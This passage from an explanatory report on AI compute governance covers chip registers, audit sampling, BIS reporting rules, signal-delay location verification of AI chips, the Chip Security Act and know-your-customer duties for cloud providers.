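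The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one organisation has all 10,000 chips and can connect them. Late paperwork or unreported failures would probably explain many of the missing chips. The total can't distinguish these cases, but the individual records can help. BIS would have good reason to investigate if 10,000 chips disappeared from one distributor in a month, but less cause for alarm if 2,000 owners had each lost track of five.

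An owner can hide chips by reporting them as scrapped. If owners reported scrapping 50,000 of the million chips in a year, and a fifth of those reports were false, 10,000 chips would be hidden. Shavit suggests investigating when a single owner loses or destroys a large number of chips. A stricter rule would count a chip as retired only when the maker or an auditor has received the remains.

The records can also be consistent even if a factory never declared some of its chips. If it made 1.1 million and declared 1 million, the register would contain no discrepancy. This is why Shavit wants inspectors to count chips at the factory, and governments to watch sales of lithography equipment for signs of undeclared factories. To work out the number of chips from the number of wafers processed, an inspector needs the yield, or the share of dies that work, which chipmakers guard closely as a trade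 secret. Counting finished chips at the packaging plant would avoid this problem, but would miss any dies diverted before packaging.

### How many chips to check

Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of inspecting every one. If 1% of the chips on a register are not where their owners say they are, checking 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks needed rises quickly as the missing share falls, but hardly depends on the size of the register if that share stays the same. If 3,200 chips are missing from a register of one million, a 90% chance of finding at least one takes about 720 checks. If 3,200 are missing from a register of 20 million, it takes about 14,400.

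Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 inspectors could do the 14,400 checks. Under Shavit's full plan, inspectors would also examine what the chips have been computing. That would take about 232 inspectors for a world stock of 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world's total computing power probably passed that of this hypothetical stock in 2026.

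These figures make auditing look easier than it would be. A missing chip shows only that the register contains an error, and auditors would then have to find out whether the cause was a clerical mistake or diversion. Random checks also cannot find chips that were never registered. Spreading the checks over thousands of sites in dozens of countries would add travel and negotiation to every inspection.

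BIS would struggle to do this work itself. IAPS reports that, as of July 2026, the agency was having trouble with its existing checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS thinks even that would not be enough. It suggests that BIS set up a system to accredit private auditors, which does not yet exist. Private auditors would allow more inspections without a large rise in government staff, though BIS would still need people to investigate their findings.

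### Which chips and which owners

A register does not need to include every processor. Shavit would leave out gaming graphics cards, which have slower connections between chips and are poorly suited to large training runs. The *ohgood* proposal would cover chips that could contribute significantly to training a high-risk model. This principle is sensible but hard to turn into a rule. For example, a minimum speed based on the H100 would exclude Nvidia's H20, even though the H20 is useful for inference.

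Governments and researchers have often drawn the line between small and large owners at around 1,000 chips:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering data centres that use more than 1 megawatt, which corresponds to about 1,000 H100s.
- A draft US export framework, withdrawn in March 2026, treated up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s as a relatively modest shipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.
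- The November 2026 rule applies to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

Any of these thresholds would catch a cluster of 3,200 H100s held by one company. But if the register exempted everyone with fewer than 1,000 chips, 11 companies could hold 10,000 between them without appearing on it. It would be better to exempt small owners from regular reports but still require the seller to register each sale. A university that bought two servers would then do nothing until it resold or scrapped them, while BIS could see if one distributor had sold 900 chips each to 11 new companies at the same address. Sellers could also file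 one record per server instead of one per chip, which would cut the number of records by a factor of eight for standard eight-chip servers.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for a low threshold, on the grounds that a register is cheap to run and that a government could later extend stricter oversight to any chips already on it. The cost argument is stronger for data-centre operators, who keep inventories anyway, than for small laboratories with no compliance staff. Some owners might resist even a register that imposes no restrictions because, as Convergence Analysis acknowledges, registration would make it easier to limit an organisation's computing power later.

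Shavit wrote in 2023 that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to locate some of them. Nvidia alone has since sold millions more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of chips already sold, based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. For many chips, these records would identify only a server assembler in Taiwan, which would then have to say where it sent the servers.

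AI chip sales are rising so fast that a register that began in January 2026 and covered only new chips would include more than half of the world's AI compute by the end of the year. That would help estimate who has the most computing power, but it would do little to rule out hidden clusters. The unregistered chips would still amount to millions of H100-equivalents, and holders of smuggled chips would have no reason to take part in a census. The census would at least produce a list of serial numbers that nobody had claimed, and Nvidia could alert BIS if someone later asked it to repair one of those chips.

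### BIS's 2024 proposal

The closest official attempt at a register covered clusters of chips rather than individual chips. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed collecting regular reports from the owners of very large clusters and the developers of very large models. It followed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to find out where such clusters were and how much computing power they had.

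Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify BIS if it acquired, built or came to possess a cluster with a peak speed above the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. It would also have had to report any training run above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

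Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter to describe any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Once a company had reported, it would have had to keep reporting until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to declare. The proposal's listed topics for BIS's questions all concerned AI models, such as security during training and the results of safety tests. BIS could have asked about other subjects, but the rule did not require a list of chips, their serial numbers or their previous owners.

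The size limit was high. A peak speed of 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations, or about 100,000 counting 16-bit operations, and the proposal did not specify which to count. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would have fallen below the limit either way, although it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. The developer would have had to report that run under the separate rule for models. The 10,000 missing chips in the example above could have trained a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering either report.

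BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits in 2024, and that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is negligible for businesses that spend billions of dollars on chips. A register of individual chips would involve many more companies, so the estimate is a poor guide to the burden it would impose. The number of clusters above the limit has also grown. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Colossus 2 has about 22 times the limit in 8-bit operations.

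Confidentiality was a larger concern than paperwork. A competitor could use a company's cluster sizes and building plans to work out how large that company's next model would be. BIS proposed to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The Act forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The ban on publication does not protect against theft, and a central list of the country's most powerful computers would be an attractive target for foreign spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

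The risk depends on how much information is in one place. Epoch AI has already located many of the largest data centres, so their addresses are hardly secret, but their exact chip counts and network layouts are more sensitive. A register could hold only each chip's number and owner, and leave details of sites and clusters with the owners until an inspector asked for them. BIS could still check that the totals balanced, though it would be slower to notice that several owners were assembling chips at the same site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to put the register on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would help governments keep a common record even if they do not trust one another, but it would not keep the entries secret or stop an owner from making a false one.

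BIS took comments on its proposal until October 2024, but appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. A new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the revocation mainly removed the instruction to use it for AI.

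Since then, BIS has returned to collecting information through export controls, including the reports under its November 2026 rule. Those controls apply when chips leave the United States or change hands abroad. They do not cover an American company buying chips for a data centre in Texas, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

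## How can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

A sales record shows where the buyer said a chip would go, but the owner can move it a week later without telling the maker or BIS. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

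Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, summarises press reports on the company. A newly formed Singapore company became its owner in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because on paper the company was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's sales records would not necessarily have shown those deliveries. McGuire writes that investigators still need to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

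US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can help with a particular investigation, but a hidden tracker works only until someone finds it, and officials can't hide one in every server. A chip register would need a check that works on millions of chips and that owners know about.

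### Seven methods and four criteria

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed comparison of ways to check a chip's location. It judges each method by four criteria. A method is verifiable if the regulator can confirm the result without taking the owner's word for it, and accurate if it places the chip closely enough to show whether the location is permitted. It is secure if a dishonest owner would find it hard to fake the result, and repeatable if the regulator can use it repeatedly.

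Of the three kinds of inspection, the inventory-management software, and the three kinds of geolocation considered, only physical inspections and geolocation by signal delay met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | An obvious way to cheat | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and checks the chips | Bring the chips back before an announced visit | Yes |
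| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Post them from wherever they really are | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film at another site, or fake the film | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the chips in the owner's machines | Alter the program or its reports | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | Feed the receiver false signals | No |
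| Network topology | An observer infers the location from the networks the chip connects to | Route the traffic through another country | No |
| Signal delay | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere closer | Yes |

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that none of the rejected methods are secure enough and that some also fail on accuracy or verifiability. Security matters most because the people a regulator wants to catch are trying to deceive it. A phone's satellite positioning, for example, is accurate enough for export controls, but phone owners usually have no reason to falsify it, while someone hiding a chip does. Satellite signals also tend not to reach equipment inside a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

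Chip engineers have suggested another method, in which each system regularly checks that the systems around it are still there. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in Semiconductor Engineering, quotes an engineer who points out that a smuggler would then have to move all the neighbouring systems together. These checks could reveal that someone had removed a few servers from a cluster. They would be much less useful against a company that shipped a complete cluster to China, because the neighbours would still be together.

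### Timing a signal

CSET calls the signal-delay method ping-based location verification. It works like the secret-key check for a chip register, but also times the chip's reply. A trusted server, called a landmark, sits at a known location. It sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the signature takes to come back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signature in advance. Another computer closer to the landmark can't sign for the chip because it doesn't have the key.

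The time sets an upper limit on the distance, since no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, not counting the time the chip takes to sign, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 km.

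Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre, or 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and mainland China, which is even further away, so the check doesn't need to be very precise in this case.

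A chip's location is much harder to check near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign its reply and the landmark doesn't subtract that time, the estimated maximum distance grows by 100 km. But if the landmark subtracts more than the shortest possible signing time, it might place the chip closer than it really is.

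Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. If a chip is within 400 km of Singapore and 1,200 km of Bangkok, which are about 1,430 km apart, it must be in a strip up to 170 km wide and about 600 km long that includes Kuala Lumpur. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so these limits will usually be larger than the true distances. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Data centres in Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor can be closer together than that.

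The method is hard to fool because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Routing traffic through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the challenge still has to reach the chip in China and the signature has to come back. To make a chip seem closer than it is, its owner has to obtain its key or corrupt a landmark.

### What the method depends on

The secret key is the most obvious target for smugglers. A smuggler who extracted it could copy it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip was used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know whether the method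 also works with millions of chips and after years of use.

The landmarks also have to be trustworthy. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking on its own customers and could lose sales if it found diverted chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each seller could claim that the next owner was responsible for the chip.

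The chip also needs suitable software. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia's chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so the company would only need to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The update could also cover chips already in use, but people who hold smuggled chips have no reason to install it, so the method would work best on chips that had the update before they left the factory.

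### What a missing reply means

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested or that the data took an indirect route. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. The regulator has to follow up, and CSET recommends physical inspections for this.

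If BIS checked a million chips every day and 0.1% of the checks failed for innocent reasons, it would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the failures were independent, repeating the check would eliminate nearly all of these, because only about one chip in the million would fail by chance on two given days in a row. Real failures are often connected, because a single network fault can cut off a whole site, but most faults last hours or days. A thousand chips that stopped replying at the same time and had not resumed after a month would justify an inspector's visit.

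A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip, what it is computing, or who controls the company that owns it. An engineer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. If Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company, even a perfect location check would not have revealed it as long as its chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

The check also doesn't stop anyone from using a smuggled chip, which keeps working whether or not it responds. CSET expects the check to give BIS leads to investigate and to make smugglers spend money on avoiding detection. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. AI Frontiers is more optimistic and argues that even an imperfect check would let BIS act faster and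 with a better idea of where to look. That seems right as long as BIS has enough staff to investigate the leads, which is doubtful because it already struggles with its existing checks.

### Cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that met its criteria, signal delay and physical inspections. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the cost of each method and the expected number of diverted chips found. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

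The main reason is probably scale. Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year implies that visiting a million chips once a year would take 1,000 inspectors. Checking the same million chips by signal every day would take about 12 exchanges a second, a light load for a group of servers. Inspection costs rise with the number of chips and sites, while most of the cost of a signal system comes from setting it up.

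A result that holds in all 10 million scenarios does not depend on a single guess about prices, but the scenarios all come from the same model, so they all omit whatever it leaves out. Chips found per dollar is also an incomplete measure of an inspection's value. A late signal is only a reason to send an inspector, while an inspector who finds an empty rack can ask for shipping documents and interview the staff, and may come away with evidence for a prosecution.

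Estimates of the total cost differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version was feasible and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Both could be right if the servers are cheap but changing the firmware, getting thousands of owners to take part and investigating the alerts are expensive.

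### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It therefore combines an inventory tool, which CSET considers insecure on its own, with a form of the signal-delay check.

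Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is between 1% and 2% of the about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of what it has shipped by now. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The software relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. This excludes the 4 million Hoppers in Huang's figure. Nvidia has also warned that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

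It may still be possible to check the location of older chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, which are Hopper chips. The demonstration shows that these chips can take part in such a check, but not that the check would withstand a determined smuggler.

### The Chip Security Act

The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, and Nvidia can change it. The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and CSIS describes that version as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, which could include regular check-ins with a server. That version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

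The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the examples include signal-delay checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The bill requires only one mechanism, and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, chooses it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a company's own attestation as a further option.

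Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an older chip could be covered when its owner resold it. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. That wording would leave Commerce free to require signal-delay checks on every exported chip or to settle for a yearly inventory.

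The earlier version set shorter deadlines, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. Because the market is growing so fast, a year is a long time to wait.

Like the bill, CSET recommends giving companies a choice of methods at first, so that the industry can develop and test them before BIS decides whether to make one compulsory. But CSET would allow only methods that meet all four of its criteria. This would exclude an owner's unsupported statement, since a smuggler could lie.

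Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November negotiators were considering whether to include three chip-security bills, one of which was the Chip Security Act. Opponents, including Tiahrt (2026) in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted to keep such provisions out. The Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, when McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three measures to strengthen export controls before the end of the year.

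### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him in private that it could meet them. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the company's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

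Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is stronger evidence, because a company that makes its foreign customers use location software evidently thinks some form of location check is workable, at least on its newer chips. The association still has a point about the rest of the industry, since some of the many chip companies it represents may not have a suitable key in their chips or a network of landmarks. Calling such checks "untested" is also fair, because nobody has run them across millions of chips whose owners had strong reasons to cheat.

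### Would buyers still trust American chips?

The trade group ITI fears that the bill would drive away foreign customers, and CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor would give someone hidden access to a chip, and a kill switch would let them disable it remotely.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. This overstates the text it quotes, which says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that limits where a chip will work. A company could still add one voluntarily. The reply's main point is correct, though, because a signal-delay check needs only a short signed message that reveals nothing about the customer's data or models.

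Buyers could still reasonably worry that location checks will lead to further controls. IAPS notes in its paper on location checks that regulators could remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places if makers later added other controls to them. Knowing where every chip was would make such a policy easier for a government to carry out. The bill's sponsors could reduce this concern by banning compulsory kill switches, although a later Congress could repeal the ban.

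Hoefer (2025) argues more broadly in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking won't work at scale and that a location means little without context. The second point is right about remote renting, where a forbidden user can rent a chip that is in a legal location. It is less convincing about smuggling, because if a chip licensed for Malaysia is in Shenzhen, BIS needs little more context to know that something is wrong.

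### Are the inspections strict enough?

Some critics think the bill asks for too little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random or unannounced. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice because an owner who knows the date can hide evidence beforehand. A distributor with a month's warning could bring diverted servers back for the day or fill the racks with similar ones from elsewhere. Checking serial numbers against a register would expose the substitutes but not the returned originals.

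Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill, since the word "periodic" allows surprise visits. Commerce would need the agreement of the countries where the chips are, and inspectors who could reach a site within days. Surprise visits matter most for data centres that are disconnected from the internet. The Center for AI Safety presents on-site audits as the option that would let these sites stay offline. Inspections would then be the only check on them, and no signal would show whether the chips had been there the day before.

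## What can cloud providers see and report?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. The cloud provider renting out the chip usually knows more, because it has a contract with the customer and bills them. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A list of chip owners would therefore leave out two of the developers that regulators most want to know about.

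*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks help enforce money-laundering laws and airlines check passengers' identities. A regulator would then deal with a few providers, each of which serves many developers and can identify the largest ones. The proposal covers companies that rent out computing power for customers to use as they like, but not services that offer only a finished model. Using a chatbot over the internet, for example, would not count as renting compute.

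### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who controls them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

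The scheme would apply to any customer whose total use reached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. They expected this threshold to cover a handful of models and a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. But they reported that training compute was doubling every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, it would grow 8- to 64-fold in three years, so a threshold fixed in 2023 would cover far more customers today. They therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

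Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to collect and verify:

- the company's name, registered address, proof of incorporation and tax number
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, nationality, date of birth, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it
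- a general description of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone the customer will sublet it to

The provider would keep most of this information to itself and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include presence on the Entity List (a US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions), strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or an order much larger than today's leading models need. An American developer with known owners and an order of normal size would not be reported. A government that wanted to know about every large training run would need to impose a separate reporting duty.

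Egan and Heim suggest that providers keep a running total of each customer's compute use and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity check, the provider would cut off its access. The government could also order a provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over export controls, because nobody can take back a chip after exporting it, while a provider can shut off a rented one at any time. The advantage is smaller once training is complete, since the customer may already have downloaded the model.

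### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As securers, providers protect the models and data on their machines from theft. They already do much of this because their customers expect it. The United States sets security requirements for data centres that hold health records or defence data, and Heim and colleagues suggest it could do the same for those that hold advanced AI models. The developer would still have to protect its own systems, because a thief could steal the model from there.

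As record keepers, cloud providers store data on how much computing power each customer used. They would often hand it over only when a regulator had legal grounds to ask, such as a warrant, but the law could require them to report large training runs automatically. After an accident or an attack, the records could help investigators trace a model to the company that trained it.

A provider acting as a verifier could confirm a customer's identity and compare the training compute a developer declares with the chips it rented. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot currently check finer details, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

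Finally, a provider acting as an enforcer would restrict the access of customers that broke the rules. This role is the hardest to carry out. A developer can resume an interrupted training run from its last saved copy, so a pause mostly just delays it. But switching off chips that serve a finished model would disrupt everyone who uses it. The provider would also lose income from one of its largest customers, so it would probably want a clear order from the government first.

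### What a bill shows

Cloud providers charge for AI chips by the hour, so their billing records show the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use. If a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 60 days, the bill covers about 23 million chip-hours, or $46 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about this one before it began.

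The bill gives an upper limit on the customer's computing:

16,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the customer would actually have performed about 3 × 10^25 operations.

The provider can answer some questions from the upper limit alone. A customer that used 16-bit arithmetic could not have reached 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. With 8-bit arithmetic the limit rises to more than 1.6 × 10^26, so the provider could not rule this out. The customer's total use would almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, because staying below it would require utilisation under about 12%.

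Besides the final training run, however, total use can include the developer's experiments and changes along the way. Egan and Heim estimate that the total could be two to four times the compute of the final run. If the 3 × 10^25 operations included all this work, the final run would have taken between about 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25, a range that spans the European threshold. The bill would give a regulator good reason to question the developer, but it would not show whether the model was covered.

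A KYC scheme would also have to specify how providers count compute. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the provider counted at rated speed, this customer would trigger the 50% warning after about 36 days and the 80% warning after about 58. If the provider assumed 40% utilisation instead, the customer would trigger neither. Rated speed is the better basis for an early warning, because the provider already knows it and the customer can't manipulate it.

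### Training or inference?

The bill would be the same whether the customer used the chips to train a model or to run one, so the provider has to infer the use from other information.

| Question | Provider's evidence | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paying? | Contract, payment details, identity documents | Good, unless the customer is a front for someone else |
| How many chips, of what type, for how long? | Billing records | Very good |
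| How hard did the chips work? | Power use and hardware monitoring | Fairly good, if the provider monitors them |
| Was the job training or inference? | Cluster layout, network traffic, changes in power use | Uncertain |
| Which data did the customer use? | None without access to the customer's files | Not available |

A customer's order gives the provider some clues about whether it is for a large training run, because these runs need thousands of chips on one fast network and customers normally specify the network they want. The pattern of use may also help distinguish training from inference. In conventional training, all the chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together for weeks. Inference consists of separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle, and demand changes with the time of day.

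Egan and Heim left the use of network traffic to distinguish the two for future research. Five months later, Heim and colleagues wrote that providers could "likely" develop methods to classify such jobs from data they already have. They were judging feasibility, not reporting measured accuracy, and they list evasion among the problems still to solve.

A provider could rely on a classifier alone only if it were very accurate, because large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which five are training runs above a legal threshold, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time. It would probably catch all five or miss one, but it would also flag about 50 of the other jobs, so around nine in ten alarms would be false. An alarm would therefore justify asking the customer for an explanation, but not cutting off their service.

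A customer could also disguise a training run, for example by adding pointless calculations to keep power use steady. This would waste some of the computing power it paid for, but a determined customer might accept that. Newer training methods cause similar confusion even when nobody is hiding anything, because a model that learns from its own output spends part of its training on what looks like inference.

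Some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from reading a customer's data. The provider can still see how many chips a job uses and how long it runs. Heim and colleagues hope that, with further research, the same technology could let a customer prove particular facts about a job, such as which safety tests it ran, without revealing anything else.

### Customers with several providers

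Suppose the customer rents 16,000 H100s for 60 days from each of three providers. Each provider calculates an upper limit of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26. Together, however, the three rentals allow up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^26 at 40% utilisation. The customer could use all of this for one model without connecting the three sites. It could train with the first provider for 60 days, then copy the partly trained model to the next and continue there. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the copy would probably take up several terabytes, which is easy to move between data centres.

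Banks have a similar problem, known as structuring. When the United States made banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money between accounts or days to stay below the limit. Structuring is now a crime, but a single bank may still see only part of the pattern.

Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information to identify these customers, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. The US government has stated that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, which is a helpful precedent. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This works only if the customer appears under the same identity on both lists, so providers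 would have to compare beneficial owners as well as company names.

Every provider could more simply report its large customers to the government, which could then add up each customer's use across providers without any provider seeing a rival's records. But the reporting level would have to be well below the legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and providers reported at 10^25, a developer would have to split its work between more than ten providers to avoid every report. A lower reporting level would also give the government information about many customers whose models were nowhere near the threshold.

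### US rules on cloud customers

The United States has no general requirement that cloud providers report who uses their AI chips. It has tried to create one through identity checks, and has separately extended export controls to some remote use of the chips.

| Measure | Main requirement | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers would identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models | Apparently never made final |
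| BIS rule on chip exports to China, January 2026 | Buyers must screen remote users, and exporters must list some of them | Published in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could control remote access to restricted technology | Passed by the House, and still in Congress on 30 July 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Providers could report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
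| BIS rule on remote access, November 2026 | Foreign data centres need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The 2024 proposal followed two presidential orders. In 2021 President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of account holders, to combat hacking. President Biden's order of October 2023 also required them to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers using similar amounts of computing power. Instead, the reporting requirement lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

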